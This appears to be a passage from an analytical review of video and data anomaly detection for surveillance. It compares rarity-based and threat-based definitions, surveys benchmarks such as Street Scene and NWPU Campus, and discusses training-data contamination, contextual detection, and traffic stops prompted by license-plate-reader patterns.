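PatchCore did better on the retinas, where the calculation gives about 67% for pairs of diseased eyes, possibly because advanced retinal disease leaves more visible damage. A melanoma, by contrast, can look as much like healthy skin as a harmless mole does.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether detectors respond to the size of a defect rather than its risk. For the manufactured goods, they sorted the same images by defect area instead. PatchCore's C-index rose from 80.4% to 87.2% on one collection and from 87.4% to 90.7% on the other. GPT-4o's rose by a similar amount on the first collection but hardly at all on the second. Cao and colleagues warn that detectors with this bias can underrate a small but serious defect, such as a severed electrical wire. Detectors might underrate a knife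 in surveillance footage for the same reason.

The benchmark has no video, and Cao and colleagues assigned the severity levels themselves in four of the six collections. In the dog collection, severity does not mean risk. For a detector trained on golden retrievers, a cat is a moderate anomaly and a flower is the most severe. The vision–language models date from 2024, so newer ones might do better.

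*CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) collected people's judgments of rarity and severity, using photographs from four Reddit forums devoted to annoying, confusing or unsafe sights. Three annotators rated each of 334 anomalies for severity, from needing no action to needing immediate action, and for surprise, from common to extremely rare. The rank correlation between the two ratings was 0.52, so more surprising anomalies tended to be rated as more severe, with many exceptions.

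That correlation may be higher than it would be in street-camera footage. People post pictures that strike them as odd, so familiar dangers are probably missing. The annotators also judged rarity by impression, and the same people gave both ratings.

Some newer video detectors estimate severity directly. *Probe-VAD* (2026) asks a vision–language model whether a clip passes each of a series of increasing severity levels. On a collection with 360 test videos, using more levels improved the ranking, though a moderate number of levels gave most of the gain. But the test measured how well the scores separated anomalous from normal footage, so it does not show that the most severe events ranked highest.

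The wording of such questions matters too. Song and Lee's video prompt has the model rate how "anomalous, suspicious, violent, criminal, or dangerous" a clip is on a single scale. A model could reasonably give a high score to a man walking backwards because he is anomalous and to a stabbing because it is violent, and readers could not tell from the score which meaning the model had used.

In computer security, a detector can succeed on one system and fail on another. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) examines software that looks for attacks in records of what a computer's programs do. On one set of records, a detector called Theseus scored many attack processes well above ordinary activity. On another, unfamiliar features raised the scores of both attacks and unusual but harmless programs. On two more, attacks tended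 to score higher than harmless activity, but almost no attacks passed the alert threshold. These results fit the derivation, in which how useful rarity is depends on where the harmful events lie.

Deviation can track severity closely when everyone is trying to do the same thing. *Quantifying impairment and disease severity using AI models trained on healthy subjects* describes a score based on how confident a model trained only on healthy people is when it analyzes a patient. One test used video and motion-sensor data from 29 healthy people and 51 stroke patients who performed the same nine rehabilitation activities. The score correlated highly with independent assessments of impairment. In another test, on knee scans, it also correlated highly with independent assessments of arthritis. Since the rehabilitation activities were fixed, impairment was probably the main reason patients moved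 differently. People on a street move differently for many other reasons, such as being late or carrying something heavy.

### The case for rarity

The best evidence for ranking by rarity comes from a hospital study, *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012), which tested whether unusual treatment decisions are often mistakes. The researchers used the records of 2,878 heart surgery patients to estimate how likely doctors were to order each drug or laboratory test for a patient in a given condition. The anomaly score was one minus the probability of the doctors' actual decision. A decision raised an alert only if it looked unusual both when the doctors made it and at the next daily check.

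Fifteen physicians, in groups of three, judged 222 alerts about later patients. A majority of the group found the alert useful in 55% of cases. That share rose from 25% for alerts with the lowest scores to 66% for those with the highest, so more unusual decisions were more often worth checking. But a randomly chosen useful alert scored higher than a randomly chosen useless one only about 64% of the time.

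The study has several limits. Every alert concerned one of the most unusual decisions about that drug or test, and the selection favored patients with several alerts. The physicians often disagreed about which alerts were useful. One false alarm recommended continuing heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, for a patient whom surgeons had taken back to the operating room because of bleeding. That fact was only in the written notes, which the software did not use.

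Hauskrecht and colleagues compare their results favorably with those of drug-safety systems built on expert rules, where clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts. Hospitals may suit the rarity definition unusually well. Doctors are trying to treat patients correctly, so common practice is mostly good practice, and a mistake can involve any of hundreds of drugs and tests. Both facts bring the threat distribution closer to an even spread. Street surveillance lacks the first advantage, because nobody has checked that common behavior on a street is harmless.

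The hospital system also needed no list of possible mistakes, which is the strongest argument for using rarity in surveillance. Ruff and colleagues observe that labeled anomalies are often unavailable, and that when there are some, they are usually too few to represent every kind.

Ranking by rarity can also catch harms that nobody has thought of. In the invented day, ranking by past harm rates never produces an alert about a cyclist, because no cyclist has yet hurt anyone. If someone on a bicycle began snatching phones, that ranking would miss every theft until staff learned of one by other means, while ranking by rarity would include the cyclist in its alerts from the first day.

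More generally, starting with the rarest kinds of event lets a guard check as many kinds as possible with a given number of alerts. In the example, 500 alerts cover every instance of four of the six kinds. If a new harm were equally likely to appear in any of the six, no other use of the alerts would be more likely to catch it. This again assumes that harm is spread evenly, which is reasonable here because nobody knows where a new harm will appear. The argument is weaker against people who know about the camera and can choose to act like everyone else, and it still depends on how the developer divided events into kinds.

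Rarity may therefore be more useful for narrowing down the footage than for choosing the final alerts. Cao and colleagues suggest using a conventional detector to find anomalies and then a vision-language model to rate their severity. In the invented day, if the detector passed on the 2,000 rarest events instead of 500, it would discard 98% of the footage and keep all 31 harms. The model would then have to pick them out from 1,969 harmless events. This works only because none of the 98,000 people who were simply walking did any harm. If the thieves had walked like everyone else, the detector would have discarded nearly all of them.

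## Which harmless acts are flagged, and which harms pass as normal?

### One day on a campus walkway

In *A Day on Campus*, Mantini, Li and Shah (2020) published 24 continuous hours of video from one camera above a university walkway and labeled every event they considered infrequent. They note that researchers define anomalies either as known activities, such as crimes, or as rare events. They use the second definition and therefore write of "low-frequency events" rather than anomalous ones. They consider less probable events more anomalous, but concede that very improbable events are not necessarily more significant for surveillance.

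They estimated that 31,675 people walked past that day, and they labeled 721 rare events of 25 kinds. The table sorts these events by how much they might interest a security guard, a judgment that does not come from the dataset.

| Possible interest to a guard | Kinds of event, with counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Worth a look | Running (8), crowd gathering (3), bag left behind (2), truck on walkway (1) | 14 |
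| Might break a local rule | Riding a bike (196), walking on grass (141), riding a skateboard (34), vending (16), smoking (1) | 388 |
| No obvious interest | Driving a golf cart (102), walking with a suitcase (41), having a conversation (38), birds flying (27), walking with a bike (24), pushing a cart (21), standing on walkway (14), bending (14), walking a dog (10), riding a mobility scooter (9), group of people (7), cat or dog (5), holding a sign (3), walking with balloons (2), riding a knee scooter (1) | 318 |
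| Camera problem | Overexposed picture (1) | 1 |

Only 14 of the 721 events (2%) are in the first row. That number would double if a guard should also check on people standing on the walkway, and a campus that bans cycling there might care about the 196 cyclists. But none of the 25 kinds of event is a theft, an assault or an accident, so a detector that found all 721 events would have shown the guard no known harm.

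Each kind of event is rare compared with walking, yet 97,030 of the 259,123 frames (37%) contain at least one. At three frames a second, that is about nine hours of video. The labeled events lasted a little over two minutes on average, so there was often one in view. In the daytime footage that Mantini and colleagues used for testing, the share was 84%, so even a perfect detector would hardly reduce the daytime footage that a guard had to watch.

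The labeling method could also let a harm pass as normal. Mantini and colleagues marked the low-frequency events by hand, used software to find people, and labeled everyone left over as walking. If the annotators missed a pickpocket robbing someone, the thief is labeled as walking.

Mantini and colleagues also propose an accuracy measure that gives extra weight to rare kinds of event. They argue that a detector that notices someone walking a dog but misses a few cyclists is better than one that reliably finds cyclists but misses rarer events. If accuracy means the share of each kind's instances that a detector catches, then under the paper's example settings, missing one dog walker lowers the score about 12 times as much as missing one cyclist. Missing the only smoker lowers it about 1.8 times as much as missing one of the two abandoned bags. The measure rewards rarity consistently, but a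 guard would presumably want to know about the bag before the smoker.

An autoencoder performed best on daytime footage among the five detectors tested, all from earlier research. This type of model learns to compress and rebuild ordinary video, and gives high anomaly scores to whatever it rebuilds badly. It flagged 70% of frames with a low-frequency event and 7% of frames without one. A version trained and tested on night footage flagged 98% of frames with an event, but also 55% of frames without one.

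The daytime result is fairly good by the dataset's definition, but we can learn little about security from it, because flagging a frame that shows only a golf cart counts as a correct detection. Mantini and colleagues show accuracy for individual kinds of event in a bar chart without exact numbers, and write only that the autoencoder could detect events of varying frequency. Even exact numbers would cover only two abandoned bags, too few to show how well a detector finds them.

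### Street Scene's rules for normal footage

More of the anomalies in Street Scene involve misconduct. Ramachandra and Jones labeled 205 anomalies of 17 kinds, and the next table divides them by whether they probably break a traffic rule. This division is again a judgment, since riding outside a bike lane, for example, is legal in many places.

| Probable status | Kinds of anomaly, with counts | Total |
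|---|---|---|
| Breaks a traffic rule | Jaywalking (61), cyclist outside the lane (42), car outside its lane (10), cyclist on the sidewalk (7), U-turn (5), illegal parking (5), motorcycle driving onto the sidewalk (1) | 131 |
| Breaks no traffic rule | Loitering (36), dog on the sidewalk (11), worker in the bushes (8), pedestrian turning back (6), opening a car trunk (4), getting out of a car on the street (3), skateboarding in the bike lane (2), sitting on a bench (2), parking officer writing a ticket (1), car turning from a parking space (1) | 74 |

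About 64% of the anomalies are in the first row, largely because the training clips show only proper conduct. The rules for choosing those clips allow pedestrians to walk, jog or push a stroller in one direction along the sidewalk, get into or out of their cars, or stop at a parking meter. Drivers may wait in traffic or make a legal turn across it.

In Street Scene, "normal" means something close to "permitted", regardless of how common the behavior is. This definition helps find common misconduct such as jaywalking, the most frequent anomaly in the test footage.

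The list of approved conduct leaves out some legal acts. Turning back on the sidewalk after remembering something counts as anomalous, and so does sitting on a bench. An officer ticketing a car is also anomalous, although a driver standing at a parking meter is normal. Choosing training clips by rules lets a developer catch familiar offenses, but any harmless act the rules omit causes false alarms.

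The features also affect which anomalies a detector can find. Ramachandra and Jones tested two versions of a detector that compares small blocks of video with stored examples. One version used optical flow, which measures the speed and direction of movement in each part of the picture. The detectors did best on jaywalkers, illegal U-turns, and cars or cyclists outside their lanes, all of which involve movement unusual for that part of the scene.

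Loitering was "completely invisible" to the optical-flow version, because a person standing still has no motion to measure. The other version used silhouettes of whatever differed from the background, so it could detect some loitering at first, before the software began treating the motionless person as part of the background. Illegally parked cars were difficult to detect for the same reason. A guard might well care more about someone waiting beside a row of parked cars than about a jaywalker, although most people who wait on a sidewalk are harmless too.

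The later detector from MERL also gives reasons for its alerts. For the jaywalker described earlier, the reason is an unexpected type of object moving in an unusual direction at an unusual speed. This explanation could help a guard dismiss a false alarm quickly, but it does not include whether a car is coming.

### Bicycles, wheelchairs and thrown paper

Researchers still test detectors on two older datasets, UCSD Pedestrian and CUHK Avenue, whose labels fit the threat definition less closely. *Forward Consistency Learning with Gated Context Aggregation for Video Anomaly Detection* (2026), for example, uses both.

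UCSD Pedestrian shows two campus walkways. According to Ramachandra and Jones, its labels are "bike", "skater", "cart", "walk across" and "other". Some of these events carry a small risk, since a cyclist could hit someone on a crowded walkway, but the labels do not distinguish a near miss from a cyclist riding slowly past. The anomalies in CUHK Avenue are mostly staged and include a person throwing papers or a backpack into the air and a child skipping across the walkway. Other labeled events, such as loitering and walking in the wrong direction, might interest a guard in some places.

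Researchers disagree on how many anomalies the same footage contains. In the 12 test videos of the second UCSD walkway, *Forward Consistency Learning* counts 12 abnormal events, Mantini and colleagues list 20, and Ramachandra and Jones list 23. The counts presumably differ because some researchers treat two cyclists in one clip as one event and others as two. This matters little for comparing detectors frame by frame, but it makes it hard to estimate how many alerts a guard would get.

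*Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2020) lists wheelchairs among the anomalies on the second UCSD walkway, along with bicycles and skateboarders. A detector can therefore get a perfect score on that test only by flagging wheelchair users. The low-frequency events in *A Day on Campus* include nine mobility scooters and one knee scooter. People who use such aids are a small minority in most public places, so a detector based on rarity will tend to flag them. If guards respond to alerts by approaching people, disabled visitors will have to explain themselves more often than others, and a detector that scores better on the benchmark would make this worse.

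### How harms become normal

Street Scene's method requires someone to watch the training footage and remove anything that should not be there. Many developers will not have the time, or will not recognize every harm. Researchers call anomalies that remain in supposedly normal training data "contamination". *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) notes that the usual assumption of clean training data rarely holds in practice, because people typically don't know the anomalies beforehand.

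The training footage in *A Day on Campus* probably includes many frames with low-frequency events. Mantini and colleagues divided the day into 12 hours for training and 12 for testing, and they do not describe removing these events from the training half. Subtracting the counts for the test footage from the totals for the day suggests that about 22,000 of the 124,000 training frames (18%) contain at least one low-frequency event.

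In a detector that estimates density, the effect of contamination depends on how often an event occurs. Suppose pickpockets had robbed 50 people on the campus walkway that day. Theft would then have been more common than walking with a suitcase, stopping to talk or riding a skateboard. Of the 25 labeled kinds of event, 22 would have been rarer than theft, and therefore more anomalous under the rarity definition.

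In other detectors, a single case in the training footage may be enough to make an act normal. Ramachandra and Jones's software goes through that footage and stores any block of video that differs sufficiently from the examples it already has for that part of the picture. It does not count how often each example occurs. One jaywalker would therefore add new examples along the path that person took across the road. The software would treat these examples exactly like those of passing cars, and later jaywalkers who crossed at the same place in a similar way would get low anomaly scores. For this kind of detector, an anomaly is something that the training footage does not contain, so even a rare harm can pass as normal if it happened while that footage was being recorded.

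Several recent experiments measure the effect by adding known anomalies to the training data and treating them as normal. They use machine data or still images rather than surveillance video, so the effect on a street camera may be larger or smaller. *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (2026) adds anomalous pictures of industrial products to its training data to imitate real deployment.

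*IMPACT* (2026) tested eight detectors on time series (measurements recorded at successive moments). Between 2% and 10% of the training data were anomalies taken from the test data. Detectors that treated these added examples as normal missed test anomalies that resembled them, and their performance fell steadily as the proportion rose. This is the same failure as the missed jaywalkers. A detector may still find unfamiliar anomalies while missing those like the ones in its training data, so an overall accuracy figure can hide a complete failure on one kind of event.

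*Serial-OE* (2025) found a similar decline with recordings of machine sounds. All the methods it compared got worse as contamination increased, some faster than others. Its own method performed best at every level tested.

Results like these depend on how researchers add the anomalies. *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection* (2026), which uses still images, describes two ways of measuring contamination. Ten anomalous images added to 100 clean ones equal 10% of the clean set's size, but about 9% of the mixture. The study also removes the added images from the test set. Otherwise, a detector could miss an anomaly because it had already seen that exact picture, and the experiment would overstate how often the detector misses new events of the same kind.

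*IMPACT* proposes a detector that limits the damage from contaminated training data. It estimates how much individual training examples influence the model, uses this to find examples that are probably contaminated, and relabels them as anomalies. On two of the paper's datasets, performance improved as contamination rose, because the added anomalies gave the detector more to learn from. This is encouraging for rare harms that slip into the training footage, but the method may help less with common ones. The experiments stop at 10% contamination, and on a road where half the drivers speed, speeding cars do not stand out from the rest of the data, so there is no obvious reason the method would pick them out.

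Contamination can also be useful. If the training footage includes dogs, golf carts and wheelchair users, they stop causing alerts, as a guard would want. A month of unselected footage would therefore remove many of the false alarms on the campus walkway, but it would also train the detector to ignore any harm that occurred that month. To keep the wheelchair users in the training data and remove the thefts, somebody has to decide which events are harmful. The developer is then using the threat definition to prepare data for a detector based on rarity.

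### Drivers stopped for unusual routes

Police in the United States have stopped drivers after a roadside camera system flagged their travel as unusual. In *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, an Associated Press investigation, Tau and Burke (2025) found that the US Border Patrol monitors millions of drivers across the country. Cameras photograph license plates, and software turns each picture into a plate number and a location. An algorithm flags vehicles whose starting points, destinations or routes seem suspicious. Agents may ask local police to stop a flagged car, and the police often cite a minor traffic offense as the reason.

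The system analyzes records of where cars have been, not video of people's behavior, but it relies on a similar inference that what is unusual is suspicious. A former official told Tau and Burke that the agency learned to work out vehicles' "patterns of life" from the plate records and identify "abnormal" routes. The agency's grounds for suspicion have included driving on back roads, using a rental car and making short trips to the border region.

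These criteria reflect agents' beliefs about how smugglers travel, not just how rare a trip is. In the earlier formula, they are guesses about q(x), the pattern of harmful events. Even if the guesses are right, the probability that a particular driver is a smuggler also depends on f(x), which includes everyone who makes the same kind of trip for an ordinary reason.

In March 2022, Alek Schott, who sells oilfield equipment, drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs in south Texas for business and returned the next day. According to STL.News' *Jury Finds Bexar County Violated Driver's Rights* (2026), the local sheriff's office received information describing the trip as a "one-day turnaround", a pattern that officers sometimes associate with drug or human trafficking. A deputy stopped Schott, claiming he had drifted over a line at the edge of the road. Deputies searched his truck and found nothing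 illegal.

Schott sued, and in September 2026 a federal jury found the county liable for violating his constitutional rights. It awarded him $76, a dollar for each minute of the stop. Police1's *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* explains that Schott had to show that a county policy or custom caused the violation, so the verdict concerns more than one deputy's mistake. STL.News notes that the verdict does not make license plate readers themselves unconstitutional. The case also does not establish that an algorithm singled Schott out. Court records indicate that intelligence staff noticed his travel, so a person may have made that judgment.

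Another driver described a similar stop in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns “Suspicious”* (Stanley, 2026), an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). She said an officer stopped her during a road trip across several states and told her that a scan of her plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns". She said he also doubted that she had been in New Orleans, because the system had no record of her car there, until she showed him a museum pamphlet. The ACLU campaigns against this kind of surveillance, and the details of the stop come from the driver alone. If her account is accurate, the officer treated a gap in the camera coverage as evidence that she was lying.

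In other cases, the authorities claimed the suspicion was correct. The Independent's *Privacy activists call on California to remove covert license plate readers* describes a 2024 stop that an agent made partly because the car had taken six hours to travel about 50 miles from the Mexican border. The agent wrote that smugglers commonly delay their journeys like this. Jacobs's *Hidden license plate readers in California are feeding a federal surveillance system* reports that federal authorities alleged links to smuggling in this case and one other, and pursued criminal charges or seizures of property. These are allegations, but they are a reason not to assume that every driver with a flagged route was innocent.

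How often the system is right remains unknown. One former agent told Tau and Burke that the program found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official from another part of the agency knew of no successful cases based solely on plate patterns. After finding nothing in Schott's truck, the deputy said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Schott's lawyers infer that most of the sheriff's searches find nothing suspicious, but a roadside remark is weak evidence of how often searches come up empty.

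Tau and Burke could not find out how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route, and nobody has published how many people police have stopped because of it. The Border Patrol's parent agency told them it uses plate readers under strict rules to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that it withholds operational details for national security reasons.

Court cases cannot supply the missing rate. A search that uncovers drugs is likely to lead to a prosecution and therefore a public record, while a driver released after a fruitless search may never learn why police stopped the car. Lawsuits have the opposite bias, since people with nothing to hide are more likely to sue. Neither source includes smugglers who drove an ordinary route at an ordinary speed and passed every camera without triggering an alert.

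## What changes when context is taken into account?

People on a city street seldom run, but many of them do when it starts to rain. A detector that compares each person with everyone who passed that day would flag all the runners. It could avoid many of these alerts by comparing people only with others in the same circumstances. Researchers use the term "contextual anomaly" for an event that is unusual only given its place, time or circumstances.

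Suppose 10,000 people pass a camera in a day, 400 of them during a shower.

| | People | Running | Share running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 9,600 | 80 | 0.8% |
| Rain | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Whole day | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

If the detector flags any behavior with a share below 5%, it flags all 200 runners when it uses the whole-day share of 2%. When it takes the weather at the time into account, it flags only the 80 who ran in the dry, and they look more unusual than before because their share is now 0.8%. The other 120 no longer cause alerts, even if one of them is running off with a stolen bag.

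Let x be the behavior and c the context. The ordinary rarity definition uses f(x), the density of the behavior among all events. The contextual version replaces it with f(x | c), the density among events that share the context, and counts x as an anomaly if f(x | c) ≤ τ.

Conditioning on the weather is different from adding it to the list of features. A detector with weather as an added feature estimates the joint density f(x, c), which equals f(x | c) multiplied by f(c), the density of the context. On the first snowy day of the winter, f(c) is tiny, so everyone who walks past in the snow looks anomalous. Hong and Hauskrecht (2016) observe in *Detecting Unusual Input-Output Associations in Multivariate Conditional Data* that most outlier detectors work in this joint space and are therefore unsuitable for finding unusual responses to a given situation. The hospital study described earlier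 used context by scoring each treatment decision given the patient's condition.

### Conditional anomaly detection

A general method for using context came from Song, Wu and colleagues (2007), in *Conditional Anomaly Detection*. They argued that finding the hardest-to-detect anomalies often matters less than making sure the reported ones are interesting, because people stop using software that reports too many unremarkable events. Their solution draws on the user's knowledge of which measurements matter. On a street, it would work roughly as follows:

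1. The user divides the measurements into two groups. Environmental attributes, such as the weather, are never signs of an anomaly in themselves but affect what people do. Result attributes, such as walking speed, can reveal an anomaly.
2. The software learns from past data which results usually go with which environments. It does this by expectation–maximization, a procedure that alternates between sorting observations into hidden groups and re-estimating those groups. It might find that hurrying is common on wet evenings and strolling on dry afternoons.
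3. For a new event, the software works out which environments the current one resembles and calculates the density of the behavior in them.
4. It reports the event if that density is low. Strange weather alone does not cause an alert.

The user needs to choose the environmental attributes carefully. Suppose the hour is an environmental attribute for a camera in a freight yard. Almost everyone who appears at 3 a.m. is walking, so walking has a high density given that hour and causes no alert, even though a guard would want to know that anyone was there at all. To catch this, the user would have to treat the hour as a result attribute or have the software count how many people are present at each hour.

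The division is easier when physics connects the two groups. Catterson, McArthur and Moss, in *On-Line Conditional Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Data for Transformer Monitoring*, apply the idea to electrical transformers, with the load, the seasonal weather and the layout of the network as context. They also note that normal behavior varies from one aging transformer to another. Cameras have the same problem, since each one films a different place.

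### Learning from a single scene

Ramachandra and Jones argue that some anomalies can be learned only from footage of the same scene. Their example is a person walking in a restricted area. Video from other places cannot show that a particular patch of grass is off limits, because people may walk freely on similar grass elsewhere. A detector has to learn the restriction from normal footage of that scene, in which nobody walks on the grass. The same applies to jaywalking and to driving the wrong way in a particular lane. A developer could train a separate model for each camera, but that would still treat each scene separately.

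The argument is convincing for detectors that learn only from video, although a site manager could just mark the restricted area on the picture. But an empty patch of ground shows only that people avoided it while the camera was recording, perhaps because it was muddy. If staff take a shortcut through a restricted area every day, the footage will make walking there look allowed.

If a short recording doesn't show an activity, that is only weak evidence that the activity is unusual. Street Scene's training footage lasts about 63 minutes. If one person crosses a piece of ground every two hours on average, at random times, there is a 59% chance that nobody crosses it in 63 minutes of continuous video. If nobody does, a detector trained on that video would treat the next person to cross as an anomaly.

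### NWPU Campus

*A New Comprehensive Benchmark for Semi-supervised Video Anomaly Detection and Anticipation* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces NWPU Campus, a dataset in which the same act can be normal in one scene and anomalous in another. It has about 16 hours of video from 43 outdoor locations at a Chinese university. A car turning left is an anomaly only where left turns are prohibited. Other scene-dependent anomalies include cycling on a footpath and taking photographs in a restricted area.

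The 12 hours of training footage show only normal events, which the researchers define as walking, cycling, driving and other daily behavior that obeys the rules. As in Street Scene, this choice builds the rules into the detector, so a left turn is anomalous at any junction where nobody makes one in the training videos. The test footage lasts about 4.3 hours and contains 28 kinds of anomaly, such as stealing, climbing a fence, jaywalking, protests and dogs. Volunteers performed most of them because real ones were too rare. The volunteers also acted out harmless versions, such as walking up to a fence and leaving again, to keep detectors from just recognizing the performers. About 17% of the test frames are anomalous, but because most of the anomalies were staged, this figure does not estimate how often such events happen on a campus.

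Cao, Lu and colleagues' own detector predicts the next frame from the previous eight and uses the prediction error as the anomaly score. Its main input is small crops around people and vehicles, which show what someone is doing but little of the place. For context, the researchers added a picture of the scene with the people and vehicles masked out. The model learns to rebuild the features of each crop given this background. A cyclist where the training footage had cyclists should be easy to rebuild, while the same cyclist on a footpath should produce a large error.

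The researchers tested the detector with and without the scene input. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50%. They also rearranged part of an older dataset, ShanghaiTech, into four scenes, with cycling normal in some and anomalous in others.

| | NWPU Campus | Rearranged ShanghaiTech |
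|---|---|---|
| Best earlier detector tested | 64.5% | 76.9% |
| New detector without scene input | 65.8% | 70.4% |
| New detector with scene input | 68.2% | 82.7% |

The scene input helped greatly when the test focused on one scene-dependent act. On NWPU Campus, the improvement was only 2.4 percentage points, presumably because many of its anomalies, such as stealing, do not depend on the scene. The frame labels do not identify the type of anomaly, so the overall AUC cannot confirm this explanation. Even with the scene input, a randomly chosen normal frame received a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen anomalous one almost a third of the time.

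People did much better than the detector on a related task, predicting whether an anomaly would happen within the next three seconds. Four volunteers who had not helped build the dataset had an average AUC of 90.4%, compared with 64.0% for the detector.

### Later work on context

Other researchers have connected an act to its setting in different ways. *Hierarchical Semantic Contrast for Scene-aware Video Anomaly Detection* (2023) joins the features of each person or object to those of the background, then rebuilds only the person or object so that the background does not dominate the score. *Unveiling Context-Related Anomalies* (2024) analyzes the scene and the action separately and relates them through a knowledge graph, a structured collection of facts. To train one version on labels, the researchers had to rearrange NWPU Campus, because its original training footage contains no anomalies.

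Cao, Zhang and colleagues, who created NWPU Campus, continued this work in two 2025 papers. *Scene-Dependent Prediction in Latent Space for Video Anomaly Detection and Anticipation* describes a method that predicts compressed features of the video. *Autoregressive Denoising Score Matching is a Good Video Anomaly Detector* addresses a weakness of density-based detectors, which can miss anomalies that lie very close to normal data, such as a cyclist on a footpath who looks almost the same as one on a road. Its detector includes the scene when estimating how density changes around an observation, and gives extra weight to movement.

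In *A Unified Score Matching Paradigm for Video Anomaly Detection and Anticipation*, Cao, Liang and colleagues (2026) extend that detector to predict anomalies before they happen. They report better results than earlier methods on several datasets, including NWPU Campus. They still define an anomaly as something with low likelihood under the learned distribution of normal video. The scene makes the likelihood estimate more specific, but no part of the score represents harm.

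*Beyond Isolated Entities* (2026) deliberately leaves out scene-dependent anomalies. It tests a detector on a hand-picked part of NWPU Campus, so its result is not comparable with results on the full test set. The acts it keeps include stealing, fighting, chasing and climbing. Most of these would worry a guard anywhere, while many of the scene-dependent acts, such as cycling on a footpath or making a wrong turn, are minor violations of local rules. At least in this dataset, using context better may mostly help a detector find minor offenses.

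### The cost of finer context

Zhu and colleagues point out that what counts as an anomaly for a single camera can differ between day and night and between workdays and weekends. But each distinction a developer adds leaves fewer past events to compare a new event with.

The campus walkway described earlier had 32,396 labeled events in a day, including people walking. Splitting them by 24 hours, 20 zones of the picture and three kinds of weather gives 1,440 cells, averaging about 22 events each. Even with events spread evenly, if a harmless behavior makes up 1% of them, the chance that a cell has no example of it is about 0.99²², or 80%. The behavior would therefore be missing from roughly 1,150 cells.

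Suppose a detector flags any behavior as anomalous if it has not seen that behavior in the same cell before. On a second day just like the first, the behavior occurs about 324 times, and the detector flags about 260 of those cases because their cells contain no earlier example. Without the split into cells, it would have had about 324 earlier examples to compare with and flagged none. In reality the shortage of examples would be worse, because few people use the walkway at night and a single day rarely has three kinds of weather at every hour.

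More footage helps, but slowly. At the same rate and with the same even spread, 95% of the cells would contain at least one example of the behavior after about 13 days of video. For a behavior that makes up 0.1% of events, this would take more than four months, long enough for the season to change.

Software can reduce the shortage of examples for each context by pooling similar contexts, as the hidden groups in Song and colleagues' method do. It can then use examples from a wet Wednesday afternoon to judge behavior on a wet Tuesday afternoon. The result depends on which contexts the model treats as similar, and a model that pools too much will again flag everyone who runs in the rain.

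Philosophers of probability call this difficulty the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many classes, its frequency differs from one class to another, and the data alone do not determine which class is right. Hans Reichenbach, a 20th-century philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That is sensible advice for a developer with 1,440 nearly empty cells, but it does not settle how to divide the events. Splitting by hour and splitting by zone can produce equally narrow classes but opposite answers about whether an event is rare.

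The choice of comparison group can determine whom the police stop. Alek Schott drove to Carrizo Springs and returned the next day. The trip was unusual for a Texas driver but may have been very ordinary for someone who sells oilfield equipment. His license plate does not show his occupation, so a system that relies on plate records cannot compare him with that group.

In Song and colleagues' method, the user chooses the context by deciding which attributes are environmental. Cao, Lu and colleagues chose it themselves, giving their detector the scene but not the hour or the weather. In a commercial system, the vendor presumably makes most of these decisions, and the people on camera have no say in whom the software compares them with.

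### When normal behavior changes

Behavior that is rare this year may be common next year. A detector that still flags electric scooters when hundreds pass every day raises too many false alarms to be useful. Zhu and colleagues conclude that systems must keep adapting to new video to remain reliable.

*AAD* (Farhadi Bajestani, Heidari Rahmat Abadi and colleagues, 2018) describes a traffic-camera detector with an extreme form of adaptation. The paper treats a new object as anomalous for its first few moments in view and normal after that. For each part of the picture, the software keeps a running average of movement and flags readings that differ too much from it. A new reading normally gets a weight of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier readings in the average. After an alert, the software halves n, so new readings count for more and the alerts soon stop.

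Suppose the average is based on 100 readings, and movement then changes to a new, steady level. If the software flags the first seven new readings, which cover less than two seconds of video at normal frame rates, the average moves about 72% of the way to the new level. Ordinary averaging would have moved it less than 7%.

Farhadi Bajestani and colleagues intend the rule to stop false alarms, and it would do so if traffic sped up after roadworks ended. But the software applies the rule to every alert without checking whether it was false. If cars started racing through the junction, the software would adapt to them just as quickly.

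Slower updating only delays the point at which a detector treats a repeated crime as normal. Suppose a camera records 1,000 events a day, and its detector flags any kind of act that makes up less than 1% of the past 30 days' events. A gang then starts stealing bags in a recognizable way, 20 times a day. The detector flags the thefts at first, but after 15 days they make up 300 of the 30,000 events in its record, or 1%, so the alerts stop even though the thefts continue.

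A developer could prevent this by having a person review new footage for harm before each update, but that is much of the work the detector was supposed to save. Never updating the model avoids the review but lets false alarms build up as clothes, vehicles and habits change.

### Harms that are routine in their setting

A detector that takes context into account can miss harmful behavior that is common in that context, even when nothing changes over time. Suppose 5% of the cars that pass a town's cameras are speeding, but the share is 40% at the school crossing between 3 and 4 p.m. A detector that flags behavior seen in fewer than 10% of cars will flag the speeding cars if it compares them with all traffic. If it compares them only with traffic at the same place and hour, it won't flag those at the crossing between 3 and 4 p.m., because speeding is too common there.

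The earlier formula for the probability of harm shows what is missing. Within a context c, it becomes

P(harmful | x, c) = π(c) q(x | c) / f(x | c)

π(c) is the base rate of harmful events in context c, and q(x | c) is their density in that context. A contextual detector estimates only f(x | c), so it removes false alarms when a harmless act is common in its setting, as running is in the rain. It does not estimate q(x | c) or π(c), and π(c) may be much higher in some places and at some hours than in others. A speeding car is more dangerous at 3 p.m., when children are at the crossing, than at other times, but the detector gives it a lower anomaly score then.

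## What if the kinds of anomaly are not known in advance?

Labeled examples of harm would give a detector some information about q(x), the pattern of harmful events, but nobody can label every kind of harm before it happens. Researchers developed open-set detection for this situation. The detector trains on labeled examples of some kinds of anomaly, then has to flag both those kinds and others that appear only in testing.

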